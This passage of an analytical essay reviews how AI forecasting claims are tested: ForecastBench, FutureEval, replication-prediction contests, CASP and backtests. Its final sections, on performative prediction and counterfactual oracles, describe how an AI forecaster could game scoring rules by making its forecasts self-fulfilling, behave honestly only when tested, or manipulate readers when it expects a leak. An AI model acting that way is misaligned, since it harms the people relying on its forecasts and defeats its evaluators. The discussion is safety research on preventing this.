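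The institute gave several of these warnings itself, writing that the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, that the results could change as more questions resolve, and that they fit parity better than an AI lead. Some later accounts left out these warnings. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, and linked to the July report for ForecastBench, though that report supports "equal" much better than "beat".

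### A human baseline from 2024

In *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the report, Good Judgment objected that the institute was comparing AI systems, which keep improving, to human performance from July 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, which is a reason to check its arguments, and some are stronger than others.

Superforecasters probably haven't improved much in two years, so the age of their forecasts matters mainly because no current AI system answered the same questions. The comparison therefore depends on the institute's difficulty adjustment. On market questions, the adjustment would be unfair if the superforecasters happened to get questions where the market was easy to beat. Dominus found that forecasters do better relative to the market when the price is close to 50%, but correcting for the mix of questions only raised the superforecasters' lead over the market from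 0.0173 to 0.0179.

That check can't show whether the markets' accuracy has changed. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by a given margin is harder now, so the comparison favours the superforecasters. If prices have become less accurate, it favours the AI systems. To settle this, people and AI systems would have to answer the same questions at the same time.

Good Judgment also complained that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It cited a randomised trial in which teams were consistently more accurate than individuals. The institute's baseline is the median of 39 people's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast. One reader of Bastani and colleagues' October 2025 update thought it was unfair to compare this median with models that each compete alone. But a team of superforecasters might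 well have scored better than the median, because its members could also have learned by arguing with each other.

A third complaint is about the market questions, which the institute considers a better test of human-like judgment because many are about new, one-off events. Good Judgment points out that the institute's examples included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A model could estimate both from sports and climate data. The complaint is fair about these two questions, but they don't show how common such questions are.

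Before Good Judgment objected, the institute had already called the old baseline a weakness and announced a new superforecaster round for the fall. The results don't seem to be out yet, since Alexander spoke to people at the institute for the November article and still cited the July report. Good Judgment expects the new round to repeat the old flaw if superforecasters again answer once and mostly alone. It would prefer an ongoing public contest on questions suggested by decision makers, in which people and machines can update their forecasts.

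A new round also has to deal with human forecasters' own use of AI, which was a much smaller problem in 2024. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. The institute can allow this and compare AI with people who use AI, or ban it and test people under conditions in which many of them no longer work.

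### Copying the market price

A system could score well on ForecastBench's market questions by repeating the price it is shown. Good Judgment accused the institute of ignoring this possibility in its July report, and cited the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

Cassi's system openly uses the market price. In the version that Bastani and colleagues described in January, the system first makes its own forecast and then compares it with the price. If the two are far apart, a language model reviews the forecast and can change it. This step improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

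Combining a market price with other research can be a legitimate forecasting skill. Suppose the market gives an event a 50% chance, a system's own research suggests 70%, and the true chance is 60%. If the system submits 70%, its expected Brier score is the same as the market's, because both forecasts are off by 10 percentage points. If it moves halfway towards the market and answers 60%, its expected score is 0.01 better. To improve on the market this way, the system needs some information that the market lacks, because copying the price would only match the market's score.

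Dominus tested whether 527 ForecastBench entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, had added anything to the market price. Dominus used a bootstrap to estimate how much luck could have affected each entry's score relative to the market. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

Dominus says the test compares forecasters with the market price they were shown, but the score uses the more accurate price from the day forecasts were due, ten days later. An entry that copied the older price would therefore score worse on average than the newer price, and with enough questions it could be among the 442. The result shows that most entries did worse than an up-to-date market, which is a harder standard than the price in the prompt. In a rougher comparison with the older price, which makes no allowance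 for luck, 204 of the 273 systems on the leaderboard did no better than copying that price.

The institute's own test models forecast much better when they were given the price. The institute ran them on the same questions with and without it, and Dominus compared 2,916 pairs of forecasts from 30 runs. The price improved the score in 29 of the runs, typically by about 16 points on the Brier Index. These models couldn't search the web, so the price was probably their only recent information about the event. A system that can read the news may depend on the price much less.

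### The two entries that came closest

Two of the 527 entries beat the market by a statistically significant margin on an ordinary test, though not on the corrected one. Cassi's entry beat the market by 0.0220 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median beat it by 0.0173 (p = 0.017). Luck could explain both results, because about 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and about two of those would be expected to pass the ordinary test even if none had a real edge.

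Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters deserve an ordinary test anyway. The correction guards against picking out the luckiest of 527 results, but someone who names a forecaster before looking at the results has only one chance to be fooled by luck. The institute had singled out Cassi in July and Good Judgment had defended the superforecasters, so Dominus didn't choose either by searching for the best score. Both would also pass if the usual 5% threshold were halved to allow for two tests.

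This argument is convincing for the superforecasters, because the organisers chose them as the human benchmark in 2024, before any of the questions had resolved. It is weaker for Cassi. The institute named Cassi because it was already near the top of the same leaderboard, largely on the same outcomes that Dominus later analysed. Luck could have helped Cassi both get noticed and pass the test. A fairer test would use only questions that resolved after July 16.

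The superforecasters also saw market prices. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." If relying on the price disqualifies an AI system, it should also count against the superforecasters.

### Why similar forecasts don't prove copying

Dominus found 77 entries whose forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, including nine above 0.99. One anonymous entry, red-lizard, was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts. Some of this agreement could arise without copying, because about half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. Two forecasters who independently recognise that something almost certainly won't happen will both answer close to zero.

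A system can also match the market price without using the price in its prompt, by finding a newer one online or reading the same news as the traders. Outside teams don't publish their systems' inputs, so Dominus makes no claim about how any of those systems produced its forecasts. One way to find out would be to rerun a system with the price hidden or replaced by a false one, and measure how much its forecasts change.

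Good Judgment's other evidence on copying comes from a Financial Times test of how well AI forecasts US interest rate decisions. An AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanation of one forecast included the words "relied heavily on market-based trackers". This is better evidence of dependence than a correlation, though a model's account of its reasoning isn't always accurate. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters beat the market on such decisions, for example by staying at 100% before a cut in September 2025 while traders were in the low 90s. At a market price of 92%, their Brier score on that question would be better by only 0.0064. The Financial Times test was also a backtest, and the Federal Reserve normally makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test is weak evidence about forecasting skill in general.

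### Professionals against bots on the same questions

Metaculus's FutureEval avoids the problem of an old human baseline by having professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the ten professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Sharing forecasts partly addresses Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes, which may have given them slightly fresher news.

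Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into a team and compares it with the team of professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
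| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The bots would score −20 by giving 49% to an outcome that the professionals gave 60%. The gap closed almost completely between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and luck is very unlikely to explain a change that large. Neither 2026 season fits Good Judgment's July description of FutureEval as a contest that professionals were winning "by a large margin".

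*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the professionals' lead of 0.26 points. This doesn't mean there is a 93.5% chance that the teams are equally good. The summer interval in the table, calculated from that p-value, is wider than the spring one, so the summer test gives less precise evidence of equality even though its gap was smaller. Either team could still be ahead by about six points, the difference between giving 64% and 60% probability to what happened.

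The spring results also show how much the professionals' lead depends on the scoring rule. The professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the 99 questions. If each side had an even chance on every question, the professionals would win that many less than 1% of the time. They were clearly ahead by number of wins but only narrowly ahead on the average score, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Metaculus had used the average since the series began, so it can't have chosen that rule because it made the spring contest look close.

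Parity here refers to a team of ten bots, and a single bot is less accurate. According to Metaculus, the best bot in spring scored −4.51 against the professional team, and nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. By summer, only four professionals did. Adding more bots doesn't necessarily improve a team's accuracy. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 because the weaker bots made the combined forecast worse.

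### The Metaculus Cup

Bots and people also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. In spring 2026, people finished first and second, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. On August 20, near the end of the summer Cup, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of a person with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. A September article in The Economist, which Alexander cites as a source on the Cup, reported that AI now beats some of the best human forecasters.

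de Neufville, who works with Preseen, calls these "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". That is a sensible description from somebody with a reason to make more of them. The winner of a contest with many entrants is often one of the luckier good forecasters, and the Cup doesn't test a system that somebody chose in advance. Five bots in the top ten is better evidence than one bot in first place, though developers can enter bots that use the same models and make similar mistakes. The fall Cup won't settle the matter soon, since Metaculus (2026) lists its end date as January 1, 2027.

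De Neufville attributes much of the bots' success to the amount of research they can do. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Few people would do this for one question among many. A bot can therefore beat a skilled person without having better judgment, because it has time to look up much more.

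### What the records settled

ForecastBench fixed and published the forecasts, so the two sides don't have to dispute the basic facts. Good Judgment doesn't claim that anybody changed a forecast after the event, and Dominus could recalculate the scores from public files. The records also show that AI systems have improved greatly since 2024, which is hard to deny because FutureEval found the same trend with different questions and people.

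The institute hadn't fixed a definition of "parity", so the records couldn't be used to settle what it meant. In January, the institute projected when the models' scores would catch up with the superforecasters'. By that standard, AI had not reached parity overall in July, because the superforecasters were still first. The July report instead counted systems that were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. That standard is easier to meet with less data, because even quite different forecasters can be statistically indistinguishable in a short test.

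These scores also don't measure how well AI forecasts other kinds of questions. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the institute tested models on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Both people and AI systems have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

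For the new superforecaster round, the institute could say in advance how small a gap counts as parity, and claim parity only if the gap's whole uncertainty interval falls within that limit. If the limit were 0.01 on the Brier score, and scores varied as much as the superforecasters' did in 2024, two equally good forecasters would need about 700 resolved market questions to have an 80% chance of showing parity. They would need fewer if they tended to be right and wrong on the same questions. The 2024 superforecaster round had 90 market questions, and only 57 of them had resolved two years later.

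## Pre-registered judgments about scientific work

A judgment about a scientific claim usually takes longer to grade than a forecast of an event, because somebody first has to run another study. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for the SCORE programme to do this on a large scale. According to the Population Association of America's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026), SCORE involved 865 researchers and sampled 3,900 social science papers from 2009 to 2018. The results came out in April 2026, so anyone who judged the oldest papers when they appeared would have waited about 17 years for a grade.

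About half of the replications succeeded, but the rate depends on the definition of success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), one of the SCORE papers, applied thirteen methods of deciding whether a finding had replicated. The strictest gave a success rate of 28.6% and the most lenient 74.8%. A forecaster who gave every claim a 30% chance would have a Brier score of 0.20 under the strictest method and 0.39 under the most lenient. More data wouldn't settle which score is right, because the methods define success differently.

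### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

In 2025 the Center for Open Science, which runs the OSF registry, started a public contest to test whether software could predict whether findings would replicate. Its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) describes the first round, which used 132 claims that SCORE researchers had already tried to replicate but whose replication results were still unpublished. For each claim, teams received details of the article, the finding in words and, where available, the effect size and p-value. One claim was that people who see more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time (p = 0.006).

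Teams in the Center for Open Science's contest could use any automated method and had hundreds of older replication results for training. For each claim, they submitted the probability that it would replicate in new data. They received the first claims on October 1, 2025 and had to email their answers by October 31. The organisers then computed Brier scores with code they had posted on OSF. Each team could submit up to three sets of answers per round, and the organisers counted only the best. Teams have to publish all their answers and describe their methods when the contest ends.

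| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | October 31, 2025 | January 7, 2026 | June 1, 2026 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims graded | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap between top-rated and bottom-rated claims | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

The last row compares the replication rates of the fifth of claims that teams rated highest and the fifth they rated lowest.

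In round 1, every team scored worse than the 0.25 baseline, which is the score for answering 50% every time. About half the claims replicated, regardless of the probability the teams gave them. These scores are some evidence that nobody had obtained the unpublished outcomes.

The organisers released the round 1 outcomes as training data for round 2, and this time every team beat the baseline. Their preprint, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, compares pairs of claims in which one replicated and the other didn't. The typical model gave the higher probability to the claim that replicated 53% of the time in round 1, barely better than chance, and 66% of the time in round 2. The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on them to evaluate research.

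Earlier attempts to predict replication automatically give reason for caution. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* reports that none of three older automated methods was consistently effective on SCORE claims, while PAA describes human experts as reasonably accurate. Andrew Tyner, a scientist at the center, told The New York Times that AI predictions of replication were "still not that impressive" (Zimmer, 2026).

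Round 3 used 46 claims from a different project, on health behaviour, and replications of 41 were finished in time for grading. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had learned from the earlier rounds to expect a replication rate of around 55%, but the rate in this round was 46%. Overestimating every claim's chance of replicating by ten points would by itself worsen a Brier score by about 0.01. With only 41 claims, though, a rate of 46% could easily arise by chance even if the true rate were 55%.

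### What 41 claims can show

Suppose a team with no skill randomly gives each claim a 35% or 65% probability of replicating. If half the claims replicate, its expected Brier score is 0.2725. The team has about a 5% chance of scoring below 0.25 with 130 claims, and about a 17% chance with 41. If it submits three independent sets of guesses and only the best one counts, those chances rise to about 14% and 44%.

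If 15 teams guessed like this, about two would beat the baseline in round 2 and six or seven would in round 3. All 15 teams beat it in round 2, so luck is a poor explanation for that result. Eight beat it in round 3, hardly more than guessing could produce. The comparison is rough because a real team's three sets probably resemble one another, which makes lucky wins less likely, and because all the teams judged the same claims, so they tended to be lucky or unlucky together.

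The 32-point gap between the top-rated and bottom-rated claims is better evidence that the round 3 models had some skill. However, each of those groups contains only about eight claims per team, a fifth of 41, and the figures again come from each team's best set. Even a model with a true score of 0.20 would need about 100 claims to have an 80% chance of showing that it was better than the baseline.

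The organisers could remove part of the problem at no cost by making each team say beforehand which of its three sets counts.

### CASP's blind test of protein structures

Since 1994, biologists have run the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest to predict the shapes of proteins before the measured shapes are public. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Finding the order of the amino acids is easy, but measuring the shape can take a lot of laboratory work. Before CASP, researchers usually tested their methods on shapes that had already been published. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* explains that this can bias predictions towards the known results, even when everyone is careful.

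Every two years, laboratories tell the organisers of CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, about structures they have nearly finished determining. CASP requires the laboratories to keep the data out of papers, preprints, public databases and conference talks until the prediction season ends. The organisers publish only each protein's amino acid sequence, and entrants send in their predicted shapes. The laboratories then hand over their measurements. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* notes that independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements without knowing whose prediction they are grading. Assessors also can't compete in the part of the contest they assess.

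A group can submit several models of the same protein, but it marks one as its first choice. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that in 2024 the leading groups on protein complexes (several molecules joined together) had a smaller lead when assessors counted only first choices. Those groups were good at producing an accurate model among their submissions but less good at recognising it.

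CASP (2026) only partly fixes its measures of accuracy in advance. Assessors use the previous round's measures where possible, but can add new ones they consider appropriate. An assessor who doesn't know who made each model can't easily choose a measure to help a friend, but could still favour one type of method.

CASP provided the first good evidence for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold2 predicted about 70 of nearly 100 structures as accurately as laboratory methods, according to The Decoder's *CASP15*. The answers weren't public, and other groups attempted the same proteins at the same time. The result would have been hard to believe if it had come from DeepMind's own test on published structures, because AlphaFold had learned from such structures.

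Progress has since slowed. In 2024, even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the protein complexes to high accuracy. For the 2026 round, CASP17, the organisers concentrated on structures that AI still fails to predict well, such as antibodies attached to their targets. Partway through the season, CASP had registered 269 groups and received 25,945 submissions, including 5,668 first choices.

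The organisers presented the results in Rome at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins, immune complexes and complexes overall. The team's system generates candidate structures with several prediction programs and then chooses among them. The report relies on information from the supercomputing center, which was part of the winning team, and gives rankings but no accuracy figures. Readers therefore can't tell whether the team has solved much of the problem of predicting immune complexes or only failed slightly less often than the other entrants.

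Results from different years are also hard to compare, because the organisers look for harder proteins as methods improve. Their call for CASP17 says that a protein is probably too easy if AlphaFold3 can model it well. This keeps the contest useful, but AlphaFold3 and systems that share its weaknesses will look worse at CASP than they would on a random sample of proteins.

### Forecasting economics experiments after the results

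In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested whether AI can predict how well a policy or product will work. Vivalt gave six language models the plans that economists had registered before running their trials, and asked the models to predict the effects without access to the web. For example, the models had to predict how much a change in an online shop's pricing would raise the share of visitors who bought something.

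The first version of the study, dated October 28, covered 889 effects from 39 papers. Of the 14,103 questions initially in the November revision, 3,068 had usable results, also from 39 papers. Screening left 1,459 effects from 36 papers, all from 2026.

To compare different outcomes, Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the outcome normally varies between people. In the first version, half of the forecasts by the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, were within 0.054 standard deviations of the reported effect. On an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is an error of less than one point. Most of the effects were small, which made small errors easier to achieve. Always predicting the average effect from the other papers would have given a typical error of 0.092.

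In the revised version, Astra's average squared error was 0.021 on papers released since May, compared with 0.035 for predicting that average and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. The models also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. For each effect, they gave a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time.

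Vivalt didn't have people forecast the same effects. As another comparison, the study took older sets of similar trials and predicted each trial from the rest of its set. This method had an average squared error of 0.035 after adjustment for the larger effects in those trials. Astra's error was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

The main weakness is that Vivalt collected the forecasts after the papers were public, so this was a backtest. It relies on developers' reported knowledge cutoffs, which are unreliable. Astra's stated cutoff is April 30, 2026, and its test papers start in May, which leaves no margin for error.

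Economists also present results long before they publish a paper. Vivalt searched for early disclosures and excluded papers whose results had appeared in seminar abstracts, presentation slides or a press report. Vivalt also asked the models to report any result they remembered. They flagged some of the excluded papers but none of those in the study. This is some evidence against leakage, though predictions can reflect memorized results that the models don't report. The models also still beat the average-effect baseline after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with the ones they had predicted best, which is stronger evidence against leakage.

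The study also didn't have a closed list of questions. A question counted only if a paper later reported a matching result, and only about one in ten made it into the final sample. The reviewers who judged the matches couldn't see the forecasts, so they couldn't favour questions that a model had answered well. But the choice of sample affected the findings. On papers released since February, the average squared error of Claude Fable 5 was 27% lower than GPT-5.5's in the first version, from October, and less than 2% lower in the revision. Readers of the first version could reasonably have concluded that the newer model was much better at this task.

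A live version would use the same registries. A researcher could ask models to forecast unfinished trials, timestamp the forecasts and publish rules for matching them to results. As with other live tests, the drawback is having to wait for the results.

### Keeping the verdict from the people who check it

A backtest does have the advantage that the forecasts can't influence the results. The economists finished their trials before Vivalt's models made any forecasts. When an AI makes its judgment first, the people who run the confirming study may know what it was, and that could affect their results.

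Suppose an AI gives a claim a 10% chance of replicating and tells this to the researcher about to test it. The researcher may decide that the claim isn't worth an expensive study and recruit 50 people per group instead of 100. If the true effect is 0.4 standard deviations, the larger study would detect it about 81% of the time and the smaller one about 52% of the time. The low estimate has made a failed replication more likely, and that failure then counts as a success for the AI. Knowing the estimate could also affect which participants the researcher excludes, or how hard they look for a mistake after a surprising result.

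Blinding keeps the AI's verdict from influencing the ground truth by hiding it from anyone who could affect the outcome. Drug trials do the same when neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real drug. For a replication, the AI's developer can publish a cryptographic commitment to the verdict and reveal the verdict only after the researchers have reported their result. Whoever decides whether the replication succeeded should also do so before the developer reveals it.

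In the first two rounds of the Predicting Replicability Challenge, the SCORE researchers had finished their replications before the teams made predictions, so the predictions could not influence the results. In round 3, five of the 46 claims had no finished replication when the organisers did their analysis, so blinding the replicators to the predictions may have mattered for those five. The teams sent their answers privately, which helps keep replicators blind as long as nobody who receives the answers passes them on.

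Blinding is harder in protein science because laboratories can run AlphaFold themselves. X-ray crystallography, a common way to measure a protein's shape, records only part of the information needed to work out the structure. Researchers usually fill the gap by starting from a similar structure (Keegan, Simpkin and Rigden, 2024, *The success rate of processed predicted models in molecular replacement*), and an AlphaFold prediction can now serve as that starting point. In a test described in *AlphaFold two years on*, AlphaFold's predictions worked for 208 of the 215 structures, all of which laboratories had originally solved without such a starting point.

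That is strong evidence for AlphaFold, because the original measurements didn't depend on it. A new structure solved with AlphaFold's help is a less independent test. The X-ray data will expose large errors, but where the data are unclear, part of the prediction may remain in the published structure and later count as correct. Hryc and Baker (2022) found in *AlphaFold2 and CryoEM* that AlphaFold2 can lead to wrong structures in electron microscopy if researchers don't check its models properly against the data.

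Sealing the CASP entries doesn't solve this, because the laboratory can get much the same prediction elsewhere. Organisers can ask laboratories whether they used a predicted model, and can then report separate scores for structures solved without one. They can also compare predictions directly with the raw measurements. CASP17 planned to do this for some molecules that take several shapes, by calculating what the instruments would have recorded if a prediction were right.

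As AI gets better at predicting protein structures, the risk of missing its errors grows. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) write in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that early CASP rounds tested whether prediction methods were useful, while recent ones mostly assess how close the field is to not needing experiments. If laboratories stop measuring the proteins that AI seems to predict well, nobody will find the cases where its predictions are wrong despite high confidence.

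Researchers who run replications can also ask a chatbot what it thinks of a claim, so no organiser can guarantee that they are fully blind to an AI's verdict. Registering the sample size, the rules for excluding participants and the test of success before anyone asks an AI helps because it leaves few decisions for the verdict to influence.

Blinding can also conflict with the purpose of the judgments. The Center for Open Science hopes that automated scores will help funders spend replication money on important claims that look uncertain, which requires funders to see the scores. A funder can still hide them from the researchers it pays, and mix in some randomly chosen claims so that being selected doesn't reveal the AI's score. The random claims would also let the funder measure the AI's accuracy on ordinary research, which it couldn't do with doubtful claims alone.

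## Predictions that change the outcome

A forecaster can help make a prediction come true even if they register it early, disclose every other prediction and let a stranger grade them all. A timestamp can't reveal this, because the prediction did come before the outcome and was right.

### A bank run with two accurate forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run, with many customers withdrawing their money at once. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their own. If the AI publishes a probability p, the true probability of a run becomes

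f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the AI publishes a 10% chance of a bank run, most customers stay calm and the chance is 10%. If it publishes 90%, they hurry to the bank and the chance is 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, and so is a forecast of 60%. If the AI published 10% for each of 100 such banks, about 10 would have a run. If it published 90% for each, about 90 would. Either set of forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, with an expected Brier score of 0.09, so the scores would not show that one set had led to about 80 more bank runs.

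This is an example of performative prediction, which the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines as a situation in which making a prediction can change reality. The bank forecasts are self-fulfilling, but a forecast can also make itself wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. In this simplified example, distancing always prevents the cases, and without it they always occur. A forecast above 50% is followed by few cases, and any other forecast by many, so no forecast can be accurate.

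### Why the Brier score stops rewarding honesty

The usual argument that the Brier score rewards honesty has three premises:

1. The forecaster wants the lowest expected score.
2. If the true probability is q, a report of p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is the forecaster's error plus the event's own uncertainty.
3. The report doesn't affect q, so the forecaster can reduce only the error.

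Performative prediction makes the third premise false. The true probability is now f(p), and the expected score is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The forecaster chooses the reported probability p, which also determines the event's actual probability f(p) once people have read the report. The forecaster can therefore improve the score by making the event less uncertain. A report is honest if p = f(p), meaning it is still correct after people have read it.

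Suppose the newspaper's AI moves from an honest 90% to 91%. The true chance of a run rises to 90.6%. The error term grows by only about 0.00001, because it is the square of a small number, while the uncertainty term falls by 0.005. The AI gains more by reporting 100%, which raises the true chance to 94.6% and gives an expected score of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest 10% or 90%. The best-scoring report is therefore false and causes the most bank runs. Under the log score, which penalizes false certainty more heavily, the best report is about 97%, with a true chance of about 94%.

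A forecaster with less influence has less reason to exaggerate. Suppose the true probability is f(p) = c + αp, where α measures how strongly the report affects the event. The expected score simplifies to p² − 2pf(p) + f(p), and setting its slope to zero gives

p − f(p) = α(p − 0.5).

If α is 0.2, raising the reported probability by ten points raises the true chance by two. When the honest answer is 80%, the forecaster scores best by reporting 90%, which makes the true chance 82%. The expected score improves from 0.160 to 0.154, but the forecast is eight points too high.

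By the same formula, the error is at most half of α. ForecastBench publishes its entrants' answers a day after the deadline, so readers could in principle act on them. But if α were 0.01, the best-scoring report would be off by at most half a percentage point. This kind of gaming matters much more for a forecaster whose predictions many people trust and act on.

Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper rule, there are cases in which the only honest report doesn't get the best score. For forecasts with two possible outcomes, a rule can keep the best report as close to honest as its designers like, provided they know a limit on the forecaster's influence. The closer the best report is to honest, the more unevenly the rule penalizes errors, and it might penalize an error near 67% vastly more than the same error near 50%. With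 three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. Chan's earlier paper, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), includes audits in its model and identifies a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

These results come from mathematics and simulations of simple cases, and they don't show that any deployed AI forecaster behaves this way. Training a model on past questions doesn't reward influence, because its answers can't change what has already happened. A developer can introduce that reward by publishing live forecasts from several versions of a model and keeping the version with the best score. That version may have scored best partly because publishing its forecasts made them more likely to come true, even if nobody intended it.

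### Choosing among accurate answers

An honest forecaster may still have several accurate answers to choose from. In the bank example, 10% and 90% each have an expected score of 0.09, while 60% has a worse score of 0.24 because the outcome is less certain. If the highest accurate answer were 95%, its expected score would be 0.0475, and a forecaster that aimed only to get the best score would choose it, making bank runs likely.

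Oesterheld and colleagues discuss training methods that remove this preference. The forecaster repeatedly replaces its report with the true probability that the report would produce, without considering which report would be easiest to get right. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts below 60% ends at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends at 90%, so the starting point can still determine whether there is a bank run.

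Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, proposes that an AI report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance, which leaves the AI nothing to choose. In the simplest version, the set is the range between the probability with no forecast and the accurate answer that repeated updating would reach. If the chance of a run were 20% with no forecast and repeated updating led to 10%, the AI would report 10% to 20%. The ordinary Brier score can't grade a range, so Heitzig would instead grade the AI's internal predictions of what would happen after each possible report. But only one report is published, so the predictions about the others can't be checked against an outcome.

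*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a separate program choose between answers using published, auditable criteria, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted harm. A developer could pre-register these criteria along with the grading rule.

### The counterfactual oracle

An oracle, in AI safety research, is a system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a counterfactual oracle, which earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

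1. The operators ask a question that software will later be able to grade.
2. The oracle answers, without knowing whether anyone will read the answer.
3. A random draw hides a small share of answers, for example 1%.
4. If the draw hides the answer, nobody reads it. Software waits for the outcome and grades the answer with a proper scoring rule.
5. If the draw doesn't hide the answer, the oracle gets a score of zero and the operators shut it down. People then read the answer and use it.

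The oracle's answer affects its score only when the answer stays hidden, and a hidden answer has no readers who could change the event. The third premise therefore holds again, so the oracle scores best by reporting the true probability of the event given that nobody reads the answer.

In a forecasting test, a cryptographic seal can also stop a system from raising its score by influencing readers, provided every answer stays secret until the questions resolve. The random draw is still useful when people rely on the system outside the test. Without it, the system could learn that test answers always stay hidden, and answer honestly in tests but not elsewhere.

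Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 fictional companies. When nobody read the forecast, each company made a fixed profit. When people did read it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. They trained a small neural network only on cases where nobody read the forecast, and its error on those cases fell to zero. For a company that would make 6 if nobody read the forecast, the network learned to predict 6, but the profit rose to 7.8 when people read that prediction. A forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate when read, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

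Heitzig considers this a basic flaw, because anyone who reads the answer is no longer in the situation it describes. That is a good objection for an investor who wants to know what the company will actually earn, but it is less serious for warnings. A city that asks about flood deaths wants to know how many people will die if it does nothing, and hopes to make the forecast wrong by acting on it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about forecasts of future risks in general.

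### Hidden answers, leaks and other goals

The operators can't use the hidden answers while they still matter, and one of those answers may be an urgent warning. If the draw hides 1% of the answers, the operators lose few of them, but grading is slow. A forecaster that correctly says 65% when the market says 50% needs about 250 graded questions to demonstrate its edge, so the operators would have to ask about 25,000. A 10% draw would reduce this to 2,500, but the operators would lose the use of one answer in ten.

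When an answer is hidden, the operators also can't simply ask a second oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the first oracle might predict a world in which they have done so and read the second oracle's answer. Two companies that use separate draws would have a similar problem. If each company independently hid a random 1% of its oracle's answers, both answers would stay hidden only once in 10,000 questions, so each oracle would nearly always be predicting a world that the other could influence.

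Leaks weaken the design gradually. If one hidden answer in 20 leaks at random and affects people as much as a published one, the forecaster has 5% of its normal influence. In the example with an honest answer of 80%, α falls from 0.2 to 0.01, and the best-scoring report is off by about 0.3 percentage points instead of eight. Leaks that the forecaster can cause or predict are more dangerous, because it could give manipulative answers only when it expects a leak.

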